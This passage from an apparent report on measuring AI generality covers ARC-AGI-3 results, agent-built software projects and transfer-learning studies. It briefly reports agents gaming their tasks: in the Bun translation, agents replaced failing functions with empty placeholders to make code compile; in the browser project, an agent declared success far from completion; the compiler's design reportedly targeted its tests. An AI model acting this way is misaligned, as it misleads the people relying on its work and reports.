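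Companies that sell or promote agent software have since reported near-perfect results with older models. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a run in which Claude Opus 5 finished every level, using a harness with basic tools for searching files and running code. The post compares this with the model's official score of 30.16%. But Strands' run covered 25 games, the number in the public set, while the official score comes from the 55 semi-private games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* states that its ARC-AGI-3 results are self-reported and use public games. ARC Prize's own replay program, which has no intelligence, scores 100% on those games.

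ARC Prize's technical report describes the public games as easier than the semi-private ones, but its testing policy describes them as harder. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, which fits the technical report.

Comparing Strands' result with the official one is fairer if both use the public games. In the official test, Opus 5 finished five public games that no model had beaten before, bringing the total beaten by any model to six. With Strands' harness, it finished all 25. The 99.95% is still Strands' own claim about games that anyone could study in advance, and nobody has yet run the harness on hidden games. Strands has published its code, so others can check whether it contains anything specific to the public games.

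### Scores by November 2026

The table combines the revised launch scores in *ARC-AGI-3* with results that ARC Prize has published since, all of them on semi-private games.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Official launch set-up |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | Standard |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
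| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% | Not stated |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | Not stated |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% | Not stated |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% | Not stated |

ARC Prize's summary list gives one score per model without the harness used. The 99.95% listed for GPT-6 matches its Provider Adapter result, so the other scores above 97% probably come from that kind of harness too. Claude Opus 5 might have scored higher than 30.16% at the maximum setting, but ARC Prize only had time to test it at the high setting.

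The test has reached saturation at the top, meaning that it no longer separates the best systems. It can still separate other systems that score about the same on the grid puzzles. Inkling 2 Small, a model from the company Thinking Machines, solved 81.7% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but scored only 2.55% on the games. Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved 83.9% of the puzzles and scored 72.44% on the games. Different harnesses could explain part of that gap. Even so, a model can be good at finding the rule behind a few worked examples and very bad at finding one by trial and error.

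Nobody outside the companies knows how much their models had practised on similar games. ARC Prize had released three early games for the trial contest in July 2025, so developers had long known the format. ARC Prize looks for overfitting by comparing scores on public and semi-private games, and requires providers to agree not to keep the semi-private ones. These measures should help reveal or prevent leaks of particular games, but they would not detect practice on similar games, which would raise both scores. The rise from 7.8% to 62.7% could therefore reflect better general learning, more relevant practice or both.

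### How Astra played

Astra's replays are the best evidence that it was learning the games during play. Its notes recorded objects, positions, rules and unfinished plans in a shorthand it invented as it played. One note in the game WA30 reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", meaning that on turn 5 the player was at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west. In S5I5, a game with coloured parts that extend and retract, Astra listed in order which parts to lengthen or shorten and by how much. It used its notes to turn scattered observations into rules it could use, which GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had failed to do in their reasoning.

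Claude Opus 5 had shown something similar in July. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the model translated games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections, which ARC Prize's researchers had not seen any model do before.

ARC Prize also tried Astra in PRO-LONG, an experimental harness that lets a model write and run code. In TU93, a maze with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find its way, then added one for combat and another to predict the guards' patrols. A fourth program checked Astra's predictions against what happened on the screen. Human testers had no such tools, so this run is weak evidence of how Astra compares with people, but Astra did revise its account of the game as new elements appeared.

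In the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that leading models tend either to misunderstand a game or to play it about as efficiently as people, with little in between. It had expected efficiency to keep separating people from AI even after AI could finish the games.

The human baseline is the median number of actions taken by first-time players who finished the level, so it is a higher standard than the average person meets, but well short of the best possible play. *ARC-AGI-3* separately records the fewest actions any first-time player needed on each level and the fewest that someone who already knows the game would need. Beating the median on nearly every level is strong evidence that Astra needed little experience of each game, but it doesn't show that Astra learned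 more efficiently than the best human players.

Counting actions also leaves out everything a system does between them. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, about $342 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game before bonuses. Both Astra runs exceeded the $10,000 limit per run in ARC Prize's testing policy. Chollet's formula does not include money, but it would take into account the knowledge that Astra brought from training, for which the action-based score makes no deduction.

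### Why ARC Prize does not call it AGI

ARC Prize called Astra's result a major milestone but declined to call the model AGI. Mike Knoop, who founded the organisation with Chollet, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". ARC Prize defines AGI as covering any skill a human can acquire, and had said at the launch that a top score would not prove AGI. The games have a narrow format, fixed rules and a definite end, whereas in most of life the same action can have different results and no one can be certain when a task is complete.

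This reasoning is consistent, since 55 small games are a tiny sample of human skills. But the best models now do very well on all three ARC Prize tests, so ARC Prize, or anyone else who uses Chollet's criterion of December 2024 to deny that these models are AGI, needs to produce a new task that ordinary people find easy and the models fail. ARC Prize is considering tests of open-ended innovation and of whether AI can improve itself. Unless ordinary people find such tasks easy, a model's failure on them would not show that it falls short of AGI by Chollet's criterion.

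Games made for entertainment offer a rough check from outside the ARC series. OpenAI cites a demonstration by Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor, in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a commercial card game released after the model's training data ended. The same model had scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 a few weeks earlier, so that low score did not mean it was helpless in a new game. But the game is a sequel, and the model's training data probably included a great deal about the original. A single win also gives no success rate. Measuring how well models handle new commercial games would require testing them on many such games and counting losses as well as wins.

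## Does building large software from scratch count as evidence of general intelligence?

People usually spend only minutes on an ARC-AGI-3 game, but in 2026 AI agents took on programming projects that would take people months. Among the best documented are a C compiler, a web browser, and the translation of Bun, a large program, into another programming language. These projects show that agents can do long and valuable work. They are weaker evidence of general intelligence than their size suggests, because the agents could draw on a great deal of existing knowledge and, for the compiler and Bun, had very precise tests.

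The main accounts of the projects come from the people who ran them, who all work for companies that sell AI models or coding tools. Independent programmers have since inspected the compiler and tried the browser.

### The C compiler

A compiler translates programmers' code into instructions that a processor can run. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an experiment from early 2026 in which 16 agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for the C language. The work took two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000. The compiler has 100,000 lines of code, written in the language Rust, and can build version 6.9 of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three families of processor. It also passes 99% of most compiler test suites and can compile the video game Doom.

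The agents had no internet access and used only Rust's standard library, so they could not download an existing compiler. The result was also new for models of this kind. Carlini had given the same project to earlier Claude 4 models. The first ones could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real program.

Carlini wrote a short description of the compiler that specified a few design features and left the rest to the agents. Each agent started without any memory of earlier sessions, chose a task, and claimed it by writing a small file so that no other agent would take it. After finishing, it merged its work with everyone else's and a new session began.

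Carlini spent most of his own effort on tests and other feedback. He collected test suites, wrote scripts for building well-known programs, and watched for common mistakes so he could design tests to catch them. Late in the project, the agents kept breaking working features, so he added automatic checks to prevent this.

The kernel caused a different problem. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini solved this with GCC, a mature C compiler:

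1. The test software compiles most of the kernel's files with GCC, chosen at random, and the rest with the new compiler.
2. If the kernel works, the fault is not in the files that the new compiler handled.
3. If the kernel fails, the software switches some of those files to GCC and tries again, which narrows down the source of the fault.

If each round cleared half of the suspect files, ten rounds would find one bad file among 1,000. The agents could now work on different bugs at the same time, but only because somebody had already written a working compiler.

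Several parts of the project failed. Linux needs some 16-bit code to start on x86 processors, the type in most PCs, and limits that code to 32 kilobytes. The new compiler's version took up more than 60 kilobytes, so the compiler calls GCC for this step. The agents' assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, still had bugs. GCC also produced more efficient code than the new compiler, even with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these faults, but new features and repairs often broke something else.

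Chris Lattner, who built Clang, another C compiler, reviewed the new compiler's code and history in *The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026). He calls it "a competent textbook implementation", like something a strong team of undergraduates might produce early in a project. He was impressed that the agents had kept the design coherent across so many parts, but he saw nothing novel in it. The design closely follows LLVM, a widely used set of compiler components, and uses some of the same names.

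Lattner concludes that LLVM and GCC code was in the model's training data, and that the model in effect translated large parts of it into Rust. Carlini calls the project a "clean-room implementation" because the agents had no internet access. This kept them from copying code from the internet as they worked, but they could still have drawn on what the model had learned in training.

Lattner also found design choices that seemed meant to pass the tests rather than handle C programs in general. He expected the compiler to do badly on programs unlike those in its tests, and bug reports from users appeared to confirm this. Under Chollet's distinction between a process and its product, a narrow compiler does not prove that the model that wrote it is narrow. But a human expert would have known that the tests were only a sample of what the compiler had to do.

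### The web browser

In January 2026 Cursor, which makes programming tools, announced that its agents had spent close to a week building a web browser, FastRender, from scratch and had written over a million lines of code. About 2,000 agents were running at the project's peak, according to Willison's interview with the engineer behind it (*Wilson Lin on FastRender*, 2026).

Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes several failures before this run. A single agent lost track of its work and announced success when it was far from finished. Lin then had agents of equal rank coordinate through a shared file, but 20 of them achieved only as much as one to three would have, because they spent most of their time waiting for access to the file. They also avoided difficult tasks. In the design that worked, planning agents divided up the project and gave narrow tasks to worker agents, which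 did not communicate with one another.

Nobody intervened during a run, but between runs Lin's team rewrote the instructions after seeing what had gone wrong. For instance, the agents had pursued obscure features of the web standards and had neglected speed until the team set time limits. People therefore did part of the learning the project required, and a count of interventions during the final run doesn't include this.

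The team also supplied the official standards for web pages and for JavaScript, the language that makes pages interactive. Early on, the agents compared screenshots of their pages with reference images. The Rust compiler gave them further feedback by rejecting faulty code.

The browser was much less complete than the C compiler. In *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, a pseudonymous programmer, embedding-shapes (2026), checked the 100 most recent versions of the code and found none that compiled cleanly. Part of the explanation, by Lin's account, is that his team deliberately let agents submit code with small errors, because requiring every change to be perfect slowed the whole system down. He thinks a project run this way needs a final round of repairs before release, but Cursor announced the browser without a version that outsiders could build.

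A few days later the code did compile. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Willison (2026) describes opening Google's home page and his own blog in the browser. Both were legible and looked mostly right, although a huge plus sign appeared near Google's search button. JavaScript did not work yet, and one of the agents had switched it off.

The browser was also not written entirely from scratch. The agents included an existing library, Taffy, to calculate the layout of some pages, and an existing JavaScript engine as a stopgap. Lin attributes this to his instructions, which did not specify what the agents had to write themselves. He also says the first version's architecture could not have grown into a full browser.

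FastRender's million lines of code are a poor measure of the achievement. Willison (2026) reports in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* that embedding-shapes, annoyed by the publicity, built a rival browser in three days by directing a single agent. The rival has 20,000 lines of code and uses no outside Rust libraries, although it uses the operating system's functions for text and images. Nobody has carefully compared what the two browsers can do, but the rival displays real web pages with a small fraction of the code. This suggests that much of FastRender's code was unnecessary or that one person's guidance saved a great deal of work.

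### The translation of Bun

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, and its command-line tool has over 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory themselves. Mistakes in doing so caused many of Bun's crashes and memory leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes, but Sumner thought rewriting Bun in Rust by hand would take three engineers about a year.

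*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days in May 2026. The agents used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, and the work cost about $165,000. Anthropic had bought Bun the previous December, so Sumner was using his employer's model.

He first spent about three hours discussing with the model how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and the model turned the conversation into a guide. Agents then traced how long each piece of stored data had to remain in memory, which Rust code, unlike Zig code, has to make explicit. After a trial with three files, about 64 agents at a time translated all 1,448 files. One agent wrote each translation, two others looked for mistakes in it, and another applied the corrections. The agents then fixed about 16,000 compiler errors and every failing test until Bun passed its whole test suite on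 six platforms.

Sumner gave the agents a lot of help. They had the original program, which defined almost everything the new one should do. They also had a test suite that makes more than a million checks and works with either version because it is written in TypeScript. Sumner spent most of the 11 days monitoring the agents and reading their output. When something went wrong, he usually changed the instructions instead of the code.

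He had to do this several times. Within two minutes of starting the full translation, agents were undoing one another's work with commands that affected every agent's files. Later, when he told them to get the code to compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty placeholders. This satisfied the instruction but was useless, so he added rules for the reviewing agents to prevent it.

The finished version had 19 known regressions (faults that the old version did not have), all of which Sumner's team has fixed. In one case, which the tests had not covered, an agent left a temporary number in the code. This cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the limit.

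The translation nevertheless works well enough for wide use. Sumner reports that it fixes 128 bugs, and that Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code has run on it since June. Willison (2026) confirmed that Claude Code includes it by finding the names of 563 Rust files in his own copy.

### Why these projects might be evidence of general intelligence

Large programs require thousands of decisions that depend on one another. If a compiler's designers choose a poor internal representation of code, every later stage suffers. If a project needs 1,000 correct decisions and an agent gets each one right 99.9% of the time, it will finish without a mistake in only 37% of attempts. To finish reliably, it has to notice its mistakes and repair them without damaging the rest of the program. Lattner considers the ability to keep a whole system coherent the main advance over earlier coding tools, which wrote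 single functions or short scripts.

A model also cannot finish such a project by recalling one stored answer. No Rust version of Bun existed before May 2026, and the agents had to apply general knowledge of both languages to half a million lines of specific code. The C compiler resembles LLVM, but LLVM is not written in Rust, and an agent that knows LLVM's design must still work out why its own compiler crashes.

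People also care more about software than about coloured grids. A finished compiler counts directly under the economic definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, because people pay for that kind of work. But each project covers only a tiny part of the economically valuable work in that definition.

### Knowledge and exact feedback

The case against counting these projects as evidence is that the agents had a lot of help. Universities teach students to write compilers, the code of several good ones is public, and web standards describe in detail how a browser should behave. In Chollet's terms, much of the solution was already in the agents or in the materials people gave them. This is clearest for Bun, where the agents had the complete program in another language.

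Exact feedback makes an unreliable agent much more effective. If an agent fixes a bug correctly only half the time, but a test always shows whether the fix worked, ten independent attempts will produce at least one correct fix 99.9% of the time. Without the test, nobody would know which attempt to keep. In early January, Willison predicted that somebody would build a browser mostly with AI by 2029. He later called the existing test suites for browsers "the cheat code".

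The three projects are a rough test of ARC Prize's claim that reasoning models can automate a field if they have both good training coverage and exact feedback.

| Project | Existing knowledge | Feedback | Where the result fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | Textbooks and the code of other compilers | Large test suites and comparison with GCC | 16-bit code, efficiency, programs outside the tests |
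| Browser | Detailed public standards | Reference images and compiler errors | Display errors, no working JavaScript, borrowed libraries |
| Bun | The complete original program | More than a million checks | 19 regressions that the tests had missed |

Projects with better feedback mostly had better results. Bun had the most complete feedback and the best result, and its known faults were in places the tests did not cover. The browser had the least exact feedback and the weakest result. But Sumner used a newer and more capable model than Carlini or Lin, so better feedback may not be the main reason Bun went well.

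Knowing the techniques and having exact feedback were not enough for Opus 4.6 to make the compiler's 16-bit code fit into 32 kilobytes. The techniques are known, since GCC uses them, and anyone can check the code's size exactly. Opus 4.6 also fell short on the speed of compiled programs, even though software can measure it and Carlini had assigned an agent to improve it. A later model might succeed.

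The projects cannot show whether both conditions are necessary, because each met both at least partly. Testing this would require a project in an unfamiliar field or one whose results software cannot check.

### How much should a success change the estimate?

Suppose somebody thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain AI system has general intelligence, which is the same as odds of 1 to 9. The alternative is that the system is narrower and does well only with familiar material and exact feedback. The system then builds a compiler. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

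$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{success} \mid \text{general})}{P(\text{success} \mid \text{narrower})}$$

Building large software from scratch is evidence of general intelligence only to the extent that a general system is more likely to succeed at it than a narrower one. The numbers below are invented, and in both rows a general system has a 0.9 probability of success.

| Narrower system's chance of success | Ratio | New odds | New probability of general intelligence |
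|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.5 to 9 | 14% |
| 0.1 | 9 | 9 to 9 | 50% |

The same compiler could therefore be weak or strong evidence, depending on how likely a narrower system would be to build it. Nobody has measured that probability. Lattner's review suggests that it is fairly high for the C compiler, since he found that it used standard techniques and that the tests had shaped its design. The help that the agents had with Bun suggests the same.

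Surprise is a poor guide to how strongly a result supports general intelligence. Carlini had not expected a compiler like this to be anywhere near possible so early in 2026. But if people had given a general system a 0.09 chance of building one and a narrower system a 0.06 chance, the likelihood ratio would still be 1.5. They should then raise their estimate of what AI can do much more than their estimate of how general it is.

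The three successes are also weaker evidence together than they would be if the projects were independent, because all three depend on the same combination of programming knowledge and patient testing. A narrower system that could write the compiler would probably do well at translating Bun too, so the second success adds less than the first. If the projects were independent and each had a ratio of 1.5, together they would raise the probability from 10% to 27%, but because they overlap, the increase should be smaller.

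Unreported failures can weaken the evidence further, and companies have little reason to publicise projects that produced nothing. Suppose a narrower system has a 10% chance of success at each of ten projects, and its developer publishes only a success. The chance of at least one success is 65%, compared with almost 100% for a general system. A published success then raises the probability of general intelligence to only about 15%, whereas success in a single planned attempt would have raised it to 50%. Carlini reduces this problem by reporting how earlier models did on the same project.

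A failure can be more informative than a success. In the first row of the table, a general system would fail with probability 0.1 and a narrower one with probability 0.4. A failure would lower the estimated probability that the system is general from 10% to under 3%, a larger proportional change than the rise to 14% after a success. This holds only if a general system would be very likely to succeed, which may not be true, since many intelligent people could not write a C compiler in two weeks.

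### Building software in an unfamiliar language

Controlled tests can remove some of the help agents get. *SWE-AGI* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had agents build 22 pieces of software in MoonBit, a young programming language with little public code. They include programs that read data formats, analyse code in languages such as C and Python, or solve logic problems. Most of these programs did not already exist in MoonBit, so an agent's training data was unlikely to contain a finished MoonBit version.

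Each agent received 10% of the tests, the official specification, and a fixed list of the functions its program had to provide. The programs typically need 1,000 to 10,000 lines of code. After each submission, the agent learned whether its program had passed the hidden tests, and it could revise and resubmit. To complete a task, the program had to pass every hidden test.

| Model | Easy (of 6) | Medium (of 8) | Hard (of 8) | Total (of 22) |
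|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 6 | 8 | 5 | 19 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 6 | 7 | 4 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 10 |

These results count against the idea that agents can only reproduce code they have seen. Opus 4.6, the model behind the C compiler, wrote a MoonBit program that analyses C code. The program passed all 117 tests after about an hour, at a cost of $27. The agents also had to keep track of what they had already written. On the hard tasks, half of Opus 4.6's recorded actions were reading code, and only 13% were writing it.

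Some of the failed programs came much closer to passing than others. GPT-5.2-Codex's logic solver passed 4,305 of 4,312 tests, which still counted as a failure. The model also spent 42 hours on a program that analyses JavaScript, which ran to more than 33,000 lines and failed 14 of 618 tests. Opus 4.6 wrote almost 17,000 lines to analyse Python and passed none of the 653 tests. The older Opus 4.5 passed 397 of them, so a single fault may have stopped the newer model's program from working at all.

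The tasks are still partly familiar even though the language is not. The specifications are public, and the model may know how programmers solved the same problem in Rust or Python. If so, it has to express a known method in a new notation, which is more like translating Bun than inventing a new kind of program. The agents could also search the web and had unlimited attempts. Measuring the effect of the language would require giving the same models the same tasks in a familiar language. Zhang and colleagues do not report that comparison, so the drop on the hard tasks may come from the size and complexity of those tasks.

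Compared with Carlini's project, SWE-AGI gives stronger evidence that agents can work from a specification without seeing most of the tests. It gives less evidence about whether they can find a method nobody has taught them. The models tested date from early 2026 or before, so their failures don't show what the best models could do by the end of 2026.

### Research without an exact test

Research often lacks a test suite for checking whether an agent's answer is right. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents unpublished research questions in two case studies. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. This fits ARC Prize's claim, because the agents managed the work where a computer gives clear feedback and fell short where experts had to judge the outcome.

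Two cases are too few to establish a pattern. The original authors may also have preferred their own approach to the question, and results from human researchers new to the project might have been rejected too. But the outcome shows that it is risky to infer research ability from a working program, because an agent can write code that runs perfectly and still choose the wrong experiment or draw the wrong conclusion.

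### What would make a project strong evidence?

A more informative project would be one that a general system could probably complete and a narrower one probably could not. Several conditions would help:

- The project needs a method that the model could not have learned. A compiler for a newly invented processor would qualify if the processor worked so differently that textbook designs failed. A new programming language alone would not be enough.
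- The agents write their own tests from a description. The evaluators keep the final tests secret and allow only one or two submissions, so that agents cannot succeed by repeated trial.
- The organisers fix the instructions and the harness in advance, and publish all the help that people gave. If they change the harness after a failed run, they start again with a different project.
- They announce each attempt beforehand and report the failures.
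- Skilled programmers who are new to the problem try it with the same materials. If they all fail, an agent's failure says little about how it compares with people.

Changing the requirements halfway through would also help. For example, after the agents finish a compiler, the evaluators could announce that the processor will store its data differently. A well-designed compiler could be adapted, but one that does little more than pass the original tests might need a complete rewrite. The evaluators could then compare how much extra work the change requires from the agents and from the human programmers.

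Making a software project bigger does not make it stronger evidence of general intelligence. A browser with ten times as many features would be harder to build, but a narrower system could still work through the features one at a time if it had detailed standards and exact tests for each.

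## Does success on one unfamiliar task carry over to other tasks and domains?

Training a language model in one domain often raises its scores in others, but the evidence for this is weakest where the tasks are unfamiliar. The ARC tests do not settle whether learning carries over between unfamiliar tasks, because they score each puzzle or game separately. Other researchers try to measure generality by testing many abilities at once, which shows how much a system can do but not whether learning one thing helps it learn another.

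### Near transfer, far transfer and breadth

Transfer means using what was learned on one task to do better on another. Near transfer is between similar tasks, as when a Spanish speaker learns Italian quickly. Far transfer is between tasks with little obvious in common, as it would be if learning chess made children better at arithmetic. There is no sharp line between the two, because there is no agreed measure of how different two tasks are.

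Breadth is competence in many domains, however the system acquired it. A system can have breadth without any transfer. Suppose a developer combined AlphaZero's separate copies for chess, Go and shogi into one program that recognised the board and ran the right copy. The program would play all three games at a superhuman level, but nothing one copy had learned would help another, and learning a fourth game would take as much training as it would have without the first three.

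Predicting how a system will cope with a new task requires looking at transfer as well as breadth (the range of tasks it can already do), because transfer affects how quickly it will learn the new task.

### Tests that score each task separately

In Chollet's formula, a system begins every task with only its built-in knowledge, so one that forgot everything after each task would lose nothing.

ARC-AGI-3 rewards some near transfer within a game, because later levels build on earlier ones. It does not reward transfer between games, since the overall score does not depend on whether the player improved from the first game to the last. Players also have very little to transfer between games, because the designers tried to make the games unlike one another.

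The formula could give credit for transfer if the curriculum for one task included practice on another. This would extend Chollet's framework, in which the curriculum consists of practice on the task itself. In an invented example, two systems practise task A and then learn task B. Practice on A contains half the information they need for B. Both systems have priors of 0.1, and the generalisation difficulty is 0.5.

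| | System that remembers A | System that forgets A |
|---|---|---|
| New information about B from practising A | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| New information about B from practising B | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Total experience | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Difficulty ÷ (priors + experience) | 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1.00 | 0.5 ÷ 0.7 = 0.71 |

The system that forgets has to receive the same information twice, and the formula counts it both times. The other system scores higher because it kept what it learned.

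Continual learning is the ability to keep learning without losing earlier knowledge. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* that many current systems learn only during training or within a single conversation. They think a robust system should also retain new knowledge and skills over time. A language model normally loses what it worked out during an ARC game when the game ends, unless the harness saves it.

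A simple experiment could measure both transfer and forgetting. Several copies of a system would play the same twenty related games in different orders. If a game took fewer actions on average when it came last than when it came first, the system would have transferred something from the other games. Replaying the first game at the end would show whether learning the later games had made the system worse at it.

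### Training on mathematics and testing elsewhere

Researchers have measured transfer more directly by training a model in one domain and testing it in others. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) first examined more than 20 open-weight models trained to reason. Most of the models that did well in mathematics had not improved as much in other domains, and some had become worse in them. The training method predicted transfer better than the model's size or design did.

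Some developers had used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked solutions. Others had used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and the training software rewards its successful attempts. The models trained by reinforcement learning kept or improved more of their other abilities than those trained by supervised fine-tuning.

These models also differed in many other ways, so Huan and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They trained separate copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics questions. One copy learned to imitate correct solutions written by a larger model. Another learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers. The table gives average scores on four tests of each kind.

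| Kind of test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning: science, medicine, coding, planning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 in place of 51.0, but the four scores behind it average 51.0.)

The two copies improved by similar amounts in mathematics, but the copy trained by imitation became much worse in other domains. On a test of following instructions, its score fell from 69.2 to 42.3, while the other copy's score rose slightly to 70.0. Training only on mathematics can therefore improve or worsen performance in other domains, depending on the method, even when the questions are the same.

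The average for other reasoning probably overstates the transfer. About two thirds of the gain from reinforcement learning came from the planning test, where the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. The other three scores rose by 9.5 points on average. The original model may have scored so low on planning because it often failed to give its answer in the required form, in which case much of the improvement came from learning that form.

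The researchers' own measure of transfer, the Transferability Index, has the same weakness. It divides a model's average relative gain in other domains by its average relative gain in mathematics:

$$TI = \frac{\text{average relative gain elsewhere}}{\text{average relative gain in mathematics}} \times 100$$

On other reasoning tasks, the copy trained by reinforcement learning had an index of 79.6. A third copy, trained to imitate solutions written without long reasoning, had an index of 741.5, even though its scores fell on two of the four tests. Its index was so high because its planning score rose from 10.7 to 69.3, a relative gain of 548%, and because the index divides by the gain in mathematics, which was small. The individual scores are therefore a much better guide to transfer than the index.

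Huan and colleagues think reinforcement learning preserves other abilities because it changes the model less. They measured how far each copy's internal activity had moved from the original's. On mathematics questions, it moved 8.5 units after reinforcement learning and 19.2 after imitation. But on the tasks that need little reasoning, where the copies' scores differed most, it moved almost equally far in both (36.9 and 38.2). A comparison of how likely each copy was to choose particular words fits the explanation better, since the copy trained by reinforcement learning stayed closer to the original across different tasks.

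### New skill or existing knowledge?

An improvement in another domain does not prove that the model learned something there. The training may instead have helped it use knowledge it already had.

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) provides some of the best evidence for this. The study used reinforcement learning with different question sets, including one on mathematics and one of ordinary chat. For the chat set, a separate model scored the answers, and the model being trained never received a correct answer to compare with its own.

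| Test | Before training | After mathematics questions | After chat questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |

The paper describes most of this gain as transfer across domains. But the model probably learned the mathematics earlier, from its original training text, and then learned from either kind of practice to reason more carefully or present its answers better. A particular skill carried over from chat is unlikely to explain the gain, because practice on chat improves mathematics almost as much as practice on mathematics does.

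The gains also depended on the kind of test. Training runs with nearly identical results in mathematics and coding scored from 64.2 to 79.4 on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended answers. A model's results on questions with exact answers are therefore a poor guide to how well it will do on open-ended ones.

Training on games has also produced gains that are hard to explain. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), a collection of tasks for reinforcement learning, models trained on games improved by 21.8% on algebra and 13.1% on a group of tasks called cognition. The models had no training data from those domains, and the researchers ran each experiment three times. The paper suggests that the models had learned to satisfy several constraints at once, which would help with algebra too. This is possible, but the models did badly at the games, so they had little skill at games to transfer. They also learned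 early in training to put answers in the right format, for which they received a small reward, and this may explain part of the improvement in algebra.

Transfer appears to be much weaker when a model starts with little relevant knowledge. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports that a model trained on puzzles reached about 30% on a puzzle test, while training on other domains brought little or no improvement. Logic tasks also gained little from training on other domains. The paper explains that puzzles and logic were rare in the model's original training data, so it needed direct practice. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning mainly brings out abilities a model already has. It also suggests that transfer to unfamiliar tasks will be weak, since training data cover them poorly by definition.

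Results differ between studies. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), training on mathematics did help with puzzles, but it often reduced coding performance. The studies used different models, training questions and puzzles, so it is hard to say which difference explains the disagreement. The paper also found that after training on code, a base model gave answers in inconsistent formats, so the test software missed correct answers in other domains. Changes in score therefore don't always reflect changes in ability.

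The order of training also matters. In *When Domains Interact*, a model trained on science and then on mathematics scored 12.9 points lower in science than one trained on science alone. People also forget things, but studying one subject does not usually make them forget much of another.

These experiments show that transfer is possible and depends heavily on how developers train a model. Because the models tested were far weaker than the leading systems of late 2026, the results don't establish how much GPT-6.2's skill in one field carries over to others.

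### Why scores on different tests rise together

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Statisticians can summarise this pattern with a general factor, a single number for each person that predicts part of every score. Ilić and Gignac reported in 2024 that language models' abilities are also interrelated. These correlations do not by themselves show that a single underlying ability causes the scores, or that a good result on an unfamiliar task is a sign of it.

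Even for people, a correlation between scores on different tasks does not prove that success on one carries over to others. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, trace the dispute over such correlations to the psychologists Charles Spearman and Godfrey Thomson. Spearman attributed them to a general ability. Thomson showed that many separate abilities could also produce them, provided that each test used a large number of those abilities.

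Suppose there are 100 unrelated skills, all equally important, and each test uses 60 of them chosen at random. Any two tests will share about 36 skills, so their scores will have a correlation of about 36 ÷ 60, or 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement. Since all the tests correlate with one another, a general factor will appear in the statistics even though no general ability exists.

Language models' abilities may also rise together because developers improve many things at once. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Ilić and Gignac's paper as evidence that abilities rise with the amount of computation used in training. A developer with a large budget can also buy more text on law, more practice in mathematics and more examples of code. Its model will beat a cheaper one in all three, even if practice in law never helps with code.

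To choose between these explanations, researchers have to change one ability and see what happens to the others, as Huan and colleagues tried to do. Comparing scores across models isn't enough, however many models are included, because their developers changed many things at the same time.

Dhar and colleagues compared models' results on the first two ARC tests with their ranking on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. A model with a higher ARC score did not necessarily do better on LMArena, so neither result can substitute for the other. This disagreement does not show that ARC is a bad test, because voters may prefer a friendly style to a clever answer.

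Dhar and colleagues conclude that evaluators should stop looking for intelligence behind the scores and measure generality directly. They would test a system on a varied sample of tasks and record how its success rate ψ changes with difficulty h. They use a measure from earlier work by José Hernández-Orallo and others, which calculates the spread S of a system's successes around their average difficulty and defines generality Γ as its inverse:

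$$S^2 = \int_0^\infty (h-\bar h)^2\,\psi(h)\,dh, \qquad \Gamma = \frac{1}{S}$$

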